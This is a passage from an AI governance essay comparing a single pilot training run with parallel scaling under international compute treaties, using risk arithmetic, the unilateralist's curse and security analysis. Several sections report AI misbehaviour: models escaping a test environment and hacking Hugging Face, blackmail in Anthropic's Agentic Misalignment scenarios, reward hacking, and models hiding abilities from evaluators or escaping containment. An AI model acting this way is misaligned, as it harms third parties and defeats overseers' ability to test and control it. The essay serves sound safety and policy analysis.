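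Under the MIRI draft, the parties could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first, and other powerful states could join. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Their reasons for choosing a threshold support a low one: nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, algorithms keep improving, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

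The same power could still be used to resume scaling. If the council tripled the strict threshold, every developer would get the new limit at once, which is a parallel step. But runs in the band below the threshold need approval, so the authorities could approve one large run as a pilot under the common ceiling and study it before approving any others. Miotti's middle tier would also allow this. In both cases, whether one run went first or all developers moved at once would depend on how officials handled applications, so a treaty that left this open could merely postpone the argument.

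Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, whereas under Plan A it would be published. Under the ban, developers would return from the halt with much the same methods, so the first step would not be much larger than its official size in FLOP.

### When Washington and Beijing disagree

A common ceiling needs a way to decide when to raise it and what companies may do beneath it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that the plan doesn't have one. Its main example comes from the scenario itself. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning on the job from small amounts of data. Because research is public, the whole world soon knows. The method could be worth a fortune, but regulators approve models by studying them before release, and a model that keeps learning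 afterwards could exceed a ceiling it was under when they tested it. Any secret project would also benefit from the method.

In the scenario, Chinese regulators think one practice is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The general rule is that a practice ends everywhere once most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

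The critic objects that this is how states settle disputes without a treaty. Agreements are supposed to narrow the outcomes that raw power can produce, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does. The need is greater here because each side could destroy much of the other's computing industry. Before accepting that risk, a government would want to know what happens between a disagreement and an attack, and "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" would not reassure it. There is also little reason to think the more powerful side will be right about safety. The critic suspects that the lack of a procedure for settling disputes is no accident, since any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

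One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that even without one, public research and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present, and states could handle disputes case by case. In the interview, Kokotajlo says he hopes the yelling and bargaining will eventually give way to a more formal process run by technical experts. He draws a comparison with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly despite deep distrust (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He imagines hundreds of officials on each side doing the same.

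The critic replied that the lack of structure would keep states from signing at all. A leader in Beijing or Washington sees a rival's power to wreck the economy as a definite risk and an AI takeover as a diffuse one. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. With AI, the warning would come from a panel of experts, who might not agree.

Both sides can be right. A deal with no procedure could well be better than no deal once two governments have signed it, but that does not make them likely to sign it or keep to it. Kokotajlo's wartime comparison also gives the critic some support, since the Allies shared a visible enemy and fell out soon after defeating it. One of the plan's authors estimates a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years.

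Raising a common ceiling takes both governments, so if they disagree, the ceiling stays where it is. With continual learning, the Chinese company could carry on unless Beijing stopped it, so Washington had to find an offer or a threat that would change Beijing's mind. Yet a new method can increase capability as much as a higher ceiling can. Requiring both regulators to clear a new kind of training before any company uses it at scale would fix part of this problem. Each side would gain a veto over the other's research, which is a serious drawback, but no company would be using the disputed method at scale while the governments argued.

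No procedure will help if both regulators make the same mistake. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail through regulators approving AIs that seem safe but are not, probably early on, while the regulators are still learning the job.

### The decisions a pilot run adds

A pilot run would need a decision procedure more than a parallel step does, and sooner. Both require governments to agree on whether to raise the ceiling, but for a pilot run they must also choose an operator and a site, decide whether to stop the run if something looks wrong, rule on the finished model and settle what happens to its weights. Washington and Beijing could disagree on any of these. Plan A can start with two national regulators and work out the rest later, but a consortium cannot hire staff or start using chips until its members have agreed on who decides. Forethought's plan specifies vote shares and majorities,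 but it avoids the hardest disagreement by leaving China out of the founding group.

Suppose the 2031 dispute arose during a pilot run. The Chinese company makes its discovery at C while the pilot project is training at 3C. Keeping the company out of 3C does not settle whether it may use continual learning at C, and Washington would object just as strongly. Evaluators then clear the pilot model, which stopped learning when its training ended. The Chinese company, now a follower, wants to train a continual learner at 3C. If the clearance covers only the pilot project's methods, every follower with a new idea needs another ruling. If it covers the whole compute level, the company can build a new kind of system at that size that no pilot run has tested.

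After a pilot run, the states can disagree for longer at less risk, because the single model stays locked away while they talk. After a parallel step, five runs might be under way in national data centres, and each government would have to order its own companies to stop and trust the other to do the same. A pilot run would also give the states test results from 3C, but better evidence might not end their disagreement. In the 2031 example, American and Chinese regulators could read the same published research and still disagreed about whether to allow it.

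## How many runs bear the first risk

The main safety argument for a pilot run has three premises. A model at a new compute level may be dangerous in ways nobody has foreseen. If one project trains at that level instead of five, fewer of these models exist while nobody understands them. If the first one fails badly, the states can stop the other developers from building their own. All three premises are plausible, but they support less than they seem to, because a pilot run reduces the number of failures more reliably than it reduces the chance that any failure occurs.

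### Why a new level may be dangerous

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the American government might run a single AGI project and gives several reasons to expect surprises. Developers poorly understand how performance depends on training compute, new abilities can catch them unprepared, and future gains may come in jumps. A model could also do harm before its training ends, for instance by copying its weights to computers outside the developer's control.

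Models have already done harm before release. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's systems, including an unreleased model, broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained access to hundreds of stored secrets.

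Whether a pilot run could prevent a repeat of such an incident depends on what caused it. The flaw is local if it comes from one developer's methods, data or staff, such as a gap that one company's engineers left in their test environment. It is shared if training at that level tends to produce models that break out of tests, whoever trains them. Stopping the developers due to follow after a failed pilot prevents many failures if the flaw is shared, but very few if it is local.

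### The arithmetic of five runs

Suppose developers plan n runs at 3C. Let q be the chance of a shared flaw, which makes every run fail, and r the chance that a local flaw makes a given run fail. Let d be the chance that the states notice a failed pilot in time to stop the runs that follow. The example uses q = 5%, r = 1%, n = 5 and d = 80%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real values. The pilot counts as one of the five runs, so both designs involve the same amount of training. The example also assumes that local flaws occur independently.

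All five runs succeed only if there is no shared flaw and no local flaw in any of them. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.99⁵, or 0.95 × 0.951, which is 0.903. The chance of at least one failed run is therefore

1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)ⁿ = 1 − 0.903 = 9.7%.

This holds for both designs. The states stop the followers only after the pilot has failed, so stopping them can't prevent the first failure. If the pilot succeeds, the followers go ahead and face the same local risks as in a parallel step.

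The expected number of failed runs, meaning the average over many repetitions of the same step, does depend on the design. In a parallel step, each run fails with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or 5.95%, so five runs produce 0.30 failures on average. With a pilot, a shared flaw always makes the first run fail, but it reaches the other four runs only in the 20% of cases where nobody notices it in time.

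| Expected failed runs | Parallel step | Pilot, then four followers |
|---|---|---|
| From a shared flaw | 0.05 × 5 = 0.250 | 0.05 × (1 + 0.2 × 4) = 0.090 |
| From local flaws alone | 0.95 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The local figure for the pilot design is the sum of three terms. The pilot contributes 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. Followers after a successful pilot contribute 0.95 × 0.99 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.0376, and followers after an unnoticed local failure add less than 0.0001.

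Almost all of the gain from a pilot comes from shared flaws. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that q is 1% and r is 5%, a parallel step still produces 0.30 failures on average, but a pilot lowers this only to 0.26. The chance of at least one failure is 23% under both designs. So the case for a pilot is much stronger if the main dangers come from the compute level itself than from careless developers.

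In the five-developer example, the pilot project was a sixth body, which adds a run. With the original numbers, the chance of at least one failure rises to 10.6%. The expected number of failures is 0.16, still about half that of a parallel step.

The estimate of 0.30 expected failures also assumes that nobody stops a parallel run once it has begun. With the chip counts given earlier, the larger American company finishes its 3C run on day 100. By then the smaller American company is two-thirds of the way through its run, and the other three developers are at most a quarter of the way through theirs. Suppose the states have an 80% chance of noticing a failure at the first company and stopping those three before their models become dangerous. The expected number of failures then falls to 0.18, not far above the pilot's 0.14. But to achieve this, the states would have to stop their own companies'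 runs partway through.

### If the first failure is irreversible

Hastings-Woodhouse warns that developers may be unable to learn how to control powerful AI by trial and error, because losing control of it would be irreversible. If one failed run is enough to cause that loss, it matters little how many others would also have failed. The chance of at least one failure is 9.7%, and changing the order of training would not lower it. A pilot run would then help only if later developers learned from it how to make their own runs safer, or if the pilot site contained failures better than an ordinary data centre.

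Suppose the lessons of a successful pilot halve each follower's local risk, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.995⁴, or 7.8%. If a sixth body carries out the pilot as an extra run, the chance is 8.3%, and the lessons must cut the followers' local risk by about a fifth to offset the added run. Even perfect lessons could not bring the chance below 5.95%, because the pilot itself must run without them.

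Better containment can reduce the risk more. The next table gives the chance of irreversible harm from the same five runs if sites can contain some failures. It leaves out any lessons learned.

| Failures contained at ordinary sites | Failures contained at the pilot site | Parallel step | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| None | 90% | 9.7% | 5.2% |
| Half | Half | 7.2% | 5.3% |
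| Half | 90% | 7.2% | 3.3% |

In the third row, training one model first lowers the risk even though the pilot site is no better than the others. If the sites share a flaw, five models have a chance to escape in a parallel step, but only one does in a pilot before the states can react. However, this calculation treats each escape as independent. A model that can defeat one company's defences could probably defeat similar defences elsewhere, and if it always could, both designs would carry a risk of just under 5%.

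So the pilot site needs much better defences than usual, better even than the best company's. The states could pay for that more easily at one site than at five. They could cut the site off from the internet, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose for MAGIC, and practise shutdowns before the real run. Nobody knows whether such a site would contain nine failures in ten, and the most capable models, which most need containing, are also the most likely to escape.

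### Noticing a failure in time

The assumed 80% chance of noticing a failed pilot in time, d, also needs supporting evidence. If d is 50%, the pilot design's expected number of failures rises from 0.14 to 0.20, and if d is zero, it is 0.30, the same as for a parallel step. A model that hides its abilities from evaluators would lower d, and clearing it would expose every follower to the same flaw. With the original numbers, there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw exists and the pilot's evaluators miss it.

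The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of the difficulty. Hugging Face announced on a Thursday that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and OpenAI said the following Tuesday that its own models were responsible (Pearl, 2026, *Hugging Face Said Last Week It Was Attacked*). The victim went public first, though we can't tell from these dates when OpenAI's staff first knew. A five-day delay could matter a great deal to containment, or to four other runs already under way, but it would matter little to followers who must wait months for a gate decision.

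To catch a fault in time, evaluators have to find it, their report has to reach people with the power to act, and those people have to order a stop. If each step works 93% of the time, all three work about 80% of the time. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Technical staff would also be able to trigger an emergency pause themselves.

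Hastings-Woodhouse would also require reports at fixed intervals, whenever a listed ability appears, and each time effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms, grows by a set factor. In September 2025, that factor was two in OpenAI's safety framework, four in Anthropic's and six in Google DeepMind's. Of the three, only OpenAI's would require an evaluation partway through a step from C to 3C with unchanged algorithms. Supervisors of a pilot run would need evaluations at least that often, since a model might escape before it reached 3C.

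*Safety Cases* (2024) makes a similar argument about AI systems in use. If each of n systems independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which keeps growing with n. But if developers withdraw all their systems as soon as they catch one clear attempt, the risk is roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before they catch any. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed, developers catch 80%, and the rest fail unnoticed. The chance that one succeeds first is at most 10 in 90, or 11%, however many systems there are. The first formula gives 41% for five attempts and almost 90% for twenty. This favours a pilot run, because the agreement includes a pause after the first run, while in a parallel step several models could go wrong before anyone had time to withdraw the others.

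### Five regulators and the unilateralist's curse

The risk also depends on how many bodies can authorise a run. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group of N agents, any of whom can act without the others' consent. All of them want the common good, and each estimates the value of an action with some random error. If the action is in fact harmful, each agent has a chance p of mistakenly thinking it good, and the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The group acts whenever its most optimistic member thinks the action is good, so it acts too often even though no member is selfish or biased.

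Suppose five states each run their own gate and the step to 3C is dangerous. Each regulator studies the evidence honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly approving the step. All five refuse with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one approves. Even with three gates, for the United States, China and Europe, that chance is 27%.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the curse to AI and warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If 72 bodies could each decide alone, and each had a 1% chance of wrongly approving, at least one wrong approval would be slightly more likely than not.

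With a common gate, no regulator can open the level alone. If a single body decides and errs 10% of the time, the chance of a wrong approval is 10%. If five regulators with the same error rate decide by majority vote, the chance falls to about 0.9%, because at least three must be wrong at once. The curse is therefore an argument against separate national gates. It does not favour a pilot run over a parallel step, because both use a common gate. It could return in either design if each state decided alone whether its own developers' safety checks were good enough.

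All of these figures assume that regulators' errors are independent. Regulators who rely on the same tests and published research will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors always coincided, five separate gates, a majority vote and a single gate would all carry the same 10% risk. Independent evaluators with different methods would make a vote more useful but separate gates more dangerous.

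Bostrom and colleagues point out that vetoes create the same problem in reverse. Suppose the step is safe, approval must be unanimous, and each of the five wrongly thinks the step dangerous 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is then 41%. Under these assumptions, a majority vote avoids both problems. So does letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide for everyone, though this exposes the group to that member's biases. A pilot treaty that left the decision to the host state would have much the same weakness.

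*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility can largely escape the curse. Bostrom and colleagues accept this for ideal reasoners. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act whenever the evidence looks at all favourable, but each of four agents should wait until the apparent benefit is as large as the typical error in estimating it. A regulator could follow this rule without consulting the others, but a government that expects to gain from going first has a motive to ignore it.

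*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and cites the concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour conformity. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have objected. This is a good reason not to apply the principle of conformity everywhere, but a weak defence of a lone state's decision to train at 3C, because the unilateralist's curse is worse when nobody can undo the action.

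### A single site as a target

If a pilot run puts the only 3C model in one place, thieves and saboteurs know where to find it, though it is hard to say whether this makes theft more likely. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the security of a single project with that of several. A single project has fewer security systems that could fail, and it could draw on more money and the government's best protection. But it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought considers the overall effect unclear, partly because a government could require strong security at several companies too.

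If thieves have a 5% chance of success at each of five independent sites, the chance that they succeed at one or more is 23%. A single site is therefore safer unless its own chance of theft exceeds 23%, about four and a half times the original figure. That could happen if a state that would have divided its effort among five targets concentrates on one. The comparison also holds only until followers train their own 3C models, because there are then several targets again.

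The defences would have to be exceptional. Governments keep their most sensitive secrets in sealed rooms with armed guards, no outside network connections and no personal electronics. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* predicts that a national AI project would need more protection than most of these facilities provide. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes an American programme to reach the highest of a set of defined security levels. That level covers hardware, software, staff and buildings, and aims to stop sabotage and tampering as well as theft. A shared project would also have to admit people from several countries, which Forethought lists as a disadvantage compared with a purely American project. Putting China on the supervising board would let in staff from the state that American security officials worry about most, though China would have less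 reason to steal if the treaty promised it the results.

Developers would have to guard their algorithmic insights as well as their weights. RAND, the research organisation, notes that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but that insights about algorithms are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. About a year's worth of such insights can match a threefold rise in compute, so a thief could use them to train the equivalent of a 3C model in a run at C, within the ceiling. Insights could leak from more places if five developers worked separately, but the pilot's insights would be newer. Plan A, from AI Futures Project, largely avoids this problem because its research is public.

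Theft would also undo the pilot's main benefit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, a research agenda from MIRI, argues that as powerful AI spreads, more actors can do frontier work, which makes a coordinated halt harder. In the worst case, the stolen model would be one that evaluators had just found dangerous, and someone outside the agreement would have it even though the states had kept all five developers out of 3C. Deleting the weights would remove that risk but destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

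## What one run can show about the next

Followers wait during a pilot run, hoping to learn whether their own runs will be safe. How much they can learn from the pilot depends on whether evaluators discover why it went well, and on how closely the followers' methods resemble those used in the pilot.

### Counting clean runs

As a bare count, one success is very weak evidence. Suppose every run at 3C fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a streak would have only a 5% chance of happening:

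p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

By the usual statistical standard, one clean run shows only that a way of training fails at most 95% of the time. Five clean runs lower that bound to 45%, 59 lower it to 5%, and 299 lower it to 1%. Nobody will carry out 299 runs at the frontier, so neither a pilot run nor a parallel step can establish safety by the number of clean runs alone.

Prior knowledge helps in judging what one run shows about the next. In the earlier example, a shared flaw had a 5% chance of existing and made every run fail, and the states noticed a failed pilot 80% of the time. A pilot that looks clean then lowers the chance of a shared flaw from 5% to about 1%. But much of that drop depends on the assumption that a shared flaw always causes a failure. If it spoils only half of the runs, the chance falls only to about 3%. In either case, each follower's 1% risk of a local flaw stays the same.

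Evaluators can also test the pilot's model thousands of times. If 3,000 independent tests turn up no failure, the same formula puts the failure rate per test below 0.1%. That is useful to anyone who wants to run this model, provided that the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. It is much less useful to a follower, who will train a different model.

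Followers need to know why the pilot's model behaves well. Evaluators could examine copies of the model saved during training to see when a behaviour appeared. They could also repeat parts of the training at C with one ingredient changed, or deliberately try to produce a dangerous model. If leaving out one stage of training made smaller models deceptive, every follower would know to keep that stage. Air-crash investigators can ground a whole fleet after one accident if they find a cracked part that every aircraft has. A pilot run without failures gives evaluators no accident to study, so they would have to search for near misses.

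### Similar scores, different behaviour

Two models can be about equally capable and still behave very differently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and also measures a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, it was 4%.

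Astra scores about 12 points higher than the other model on the firm's overall index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are a closer match, at one point apart in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives guessing rates of 11% for Carbon and 50% for Opus. The published scores imply that Carbon gets about 58 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, and leaves most of the rest unanswered. Opus gets about 65 right and 17 wrong, which is over three times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

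Guessing at trivia is not dangerous in itself, but it shows how much a developer's choices can affect a model's behaviour. A company that rewards lucky guesses and never penalises wrong ones will tend to get a model that guesses. If the tendency to deceive evaluators varies as much between companies as the tendency to guess, the other four companies can learn little about their own models from one company's clean pilot.

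Some dangerous behaviour appears in models from different developers. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in fictional offices. In one scenario, the model handled a company's email and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The scenario was contrived and left the model few other options, and these models are now old. Even so, models from five companies in two countries had the same flaw, and a pilot run at any one of those companies could have exposed it.

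Results may not even carry over to the same developer's next model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement, though zero failures in 100 attempts would still allow a true rate of up to 3%. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the later GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned" and finds it prone to reward hacking, or pursuing a high score at the expense of what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement and doesn't repeat OpenAI's test. But the guessing rate also rose from 50% to 59%, so at least one measured fault got worse as capability improved.

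A treaty could require followers to copy the pilot's methods closely. The pilot's evidence would then be more useful, but any flaw the evaluators missed would spread to every follower.

### How a clearance goes stale

Even a developer that faithfully follows the pilot's example will start its run later. Methods will have improved by then, so the same amount of training compute will produce a more capable model than the one the evaluators studied.

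In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate the speed of progress in pretraining alone, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained small models using the publicly available methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or a factor of 1.9 a year.

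Suppose the pilot's operator fixes its methods on 1 January. Training takes 100 days, the evaluators take 90 and the states take another 30 to vote, so the followers start on day 220. With efficiency growing 1.9-fold a year, their methods are by then 1.46 times as efficient as the pilot's. A 3C run with those methods would be equivalent to a 4.4C run with the pilot's. To stay within what the evaluators had studied, the followers would have to train at about 2C. A follower that started a year after them under the same clearance would get the equivalent of 8.3C, almost another threefold step, without passing another gate.

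The true figure could well be higher. CNAS's 2024 rate, a doubling every eight to nine months, would put the followers at about 5.4C on day 220. A 3C run is also more than 100 million times Patel and Han's budget, and some methods help more as runs get larger. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a design that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

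Progress can also come in bursts. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. They published the analysis at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The data do not show how much of the change came from better methods and how much from larger runs, so the sevenfold figure can't replace the 1.9 in the example.

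gw (2026), a LessWrong user, objects in *gw's Shortform* that there may be a mundane explanation. The post points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power it could not exploit before. If so, followers who spend 220 days on research without being allowed to train at 3C could produce a similar burst.

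A clearance could therefore expire after a fixed time, or cover only models no more capable than the pilot's. The second rule needs a good measure of capability. A regulator could compare a follower's loss with the pilot's partway through training, but would also need to test for specific abilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. A follower could match the pilot's loss but end up with a much more capable model by using a better method of reinforcement learning.

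A parallel step avoids the wait between pilot and followers, but its permission also becomes outdated. If the ceiling stays at 3C for two years, the runs at the end of that period will produce more capable models than the runs at the start. By then, the regulators would at least have earlier 3C models to study, if companies gave them access.

### Sharing the recipe

To repeat a safe run, followers would need the operator's code, its data, the tasks and rewards it used in reinforcement learning, and the order of the stages. The same information would help them, and anyone else who obtained it, build a more capable model for less money. If a treaty keeps it secret, followers will have to develop their own methods, so the pilot's good result will be less relevant to their runs.

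For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying these details could help other developers move faster. If a pilot's operator did the same, the developers that followed would get the conclusions but very little of the reasoning behind them.

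An operator could withhold part of the recipe by publishing its code and keeping its data private. This would hold back much of the capability, since Patel and Han attribute most of the gain in efficiency to data. But the developers that follow would then train on different data, and the data may be what determines whether a model turns out safe.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would instead publish almost everything. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defends this "total research transparency" in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Everyone could see anything that one AI researcher could see, and others could run any experiment that researcher could run.

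Cotra's case rests on experience at METR, which used information supplied by companies to write a report on the risk of losing control of AI. The evaluators had to decide in advance which facts might matter and explain how each was connected to misalignment. They could ask about dangers they already had in mind, but could not make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the material, and new considerations came up as soon as more experts could see it.

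The evaluators of a pilot run would have the same trouble if they relied on the operator's answers, because they are looking for dangers that nobody has foreseen. Openness would also help them check the followers. Many companies say they avoid putting too much training pressure on a model's written reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its real reasons, but several have trained on it by accident. If the research were public, rivals' engineers could spot such a mistake during the run. Cotra concedes that companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China, and expects to have to settle for a more limited system of outside audits.

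The main objection is that open research could undermine the compute ceiling. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post argues that researchers who publish freely will probably find a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The commenter cites Google's publication of the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their models, as an example of shared ideas speeding up a field. The commenter proposes instead that only researchers with security clearance could see advanced work, that sharing it would be a serious crime, and that Chinese and American officials would be present in each other's laboratories.

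One of Plan A's authors replied that such secrecy would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. Plan A restricts work on better algorithms but not the sharing of results. Another participant objected that if officials from both countries watched the laboratories, both governments would learn any extremely efficient method, and either could use it in secret. The reader agreed that this would still be very bad and defended secrecy mainly as a way to buy time.

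The danger of publishing the pilot's recipe depends on how much compute the new method needs. A third participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, publication mostly helps organisations with large data centres, which inspectors have some chance of finding. If the important discoveries work on a few hundred chips, publication is far more dangerous. Nobody can be sure which kind the next discovery will be, or withdraw a recipe once it is public.

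Delaying the release of the pilot's full recipe could reduce the danger. While evaluators study the pilot's model, its operator could give followers the safety tests and descriptions of any failures. It would share the full recipe only after the states had cleared the level. If the pilot failed, the recipe would stay secured with the weights. The delay would not help much if explaining a failure meant revealing the method that caused it, as it might with a new kind of reinforcement learning.

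### Several methods at once

Another weakness of a single pilot is that it tries only one method. The economist Richard Nelson, in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), explained why an organisation might pay several teams to solve the same problem. Early estimates of which design will work best are often unreliable. If the early stages are cheap relative to the whole project, it can be worth starting several designs, learning from them and continuing with the most promising.

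The gain depends on how much the designs differ. If their quality follows a bell curve, the better of two designs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85 and the best of five 1.16. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, and if all five teams use nearly the same design, the extra attempts add almost nothing. The differences in guessing rates suggest that today's developers vary in ways that matter.

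A good argument for a parallel step is that five companies training at 3C might find a safer method than a single consortium would, and regulators could compare the five models directly. After a pilot, later developers may copy the first acceptable method and never look for a better one, because departing from it could mean losing their clearance.

But in Nelson's setting, the sponsor can discard a bad design and lose only the money spent on it. At 3C, a losing design might escape, in which case the quality of the best of the five would matter little. Nelson's argument applies much better at C, where a failure is presumably less dangerous. Developers could try many methods there and give the pilot project the best one. But given Davidson's point about scale, the safest of five methods at C might not be the safest at 3C.

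### Waiting for someone else to experiment

If developers can learn from each other's runs, each may prefer to let another go first. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models this as a choice between two slot machines. The safe machine pays a known amount per unit of time. The risky one is either good, paying occasional large prizes, or bad, paying nothing. All players see each other's results, so a single prize proves that the risky machine is good. As time passes without a prize, they become more pessimistic and eventually stop playing it.

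When should they stop? Let λ be the rate at which a good machine pays out, and r the rate at which players discount the future. N players who act as a team should continue until the probability that the machine is good has fallen to

p* = s / [g + N(λ/r)(g − s)].

Take s = 1, g = 2 and λ = r. A lone player should stop when the probability falls to one in three, while a team of five should continue until it falls to one in seven, because all five benefit from what each one learns. But if the five act separately, each counts only its own benefit and hopes that the others will do the experimenting. In the simpler equilibria, they all stop at one in three. In more complicated equilibria, players keep taking turns and can experiment almost as much as a team would, but too slowly.

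After a parallel step, the same motive could lead cautious developers to wait until a bolder one had finished. As with unequal chip counts, one company would in effect run the pilot, but here it would be the least worried one. Total research transparency would strengthen the temptation to wait, since developers who did so would get the results without doing the run themselves.

The model leaves out two features of AI development that make too much experimentation more likely than too little, especially among companies that already compete. A player who tries the risky machine loses only its own earnings, while a failed run at 3C could harm everyone, including those who waited. Developers may also expect to profit from finishing first. A jointly funded pilot would deal with the free-riding, because the states that benefit from the knowledge would share its cost. To prevent too much experimentation,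 they would also have to stop anyone else from experimenting at 3C in the meantime.

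## Fairness among states and the advantage of going first

A government that demands fair treatment when scaling resumes may want any of four things: the same permission for its developers to train as everyone else's, equal access to the resulting model whoever trained it, an equal say in the gate decision, or an equal share of the cost and risk for every state. A treaty can meet one of these demands and fail another. The two designs compare as follows in the five-developer example.

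| | Pilot run first | Parallel step |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to train at 3C | None of the five at first, then all five on one date | All five on one date |
| Access to a 3C model | Equal if the states lock the pilot's model and later share it | Each developer has only what it trains |
| Say in the gate decision | Depends on votes in the consortium | Depends on who sets the ceiling; in Plan A, mainly two governments |
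| Cost and risk | States can split the cost of one run; everyone shares the risk | Each developer pays for its own run; everyone shares the risk of five |

A treaty can easily give all developers equal permission, but that does little for a developer with few chips. The next table shows when each developer would have a 3C model, in days after the states open the level. It uses the earlier chip counts and assumes that a pilot takes 100 days to train, 90 to evaluate and 30 to put to a vote. It leaves out any evaluation of the developers' own models.

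| Developer | Parallel step | Pilot, then own run | Pilot, then a copy of its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger American company | 100 | 320 | 220 |
| Smaller American company | 150 | 370 | 220 |
| Larger Chinese company | 400 | 620 | 220 |
| Smaller Chinese company | 600 | 820 | 220 |
| European company | 1,000 | 1,220 | 220 |

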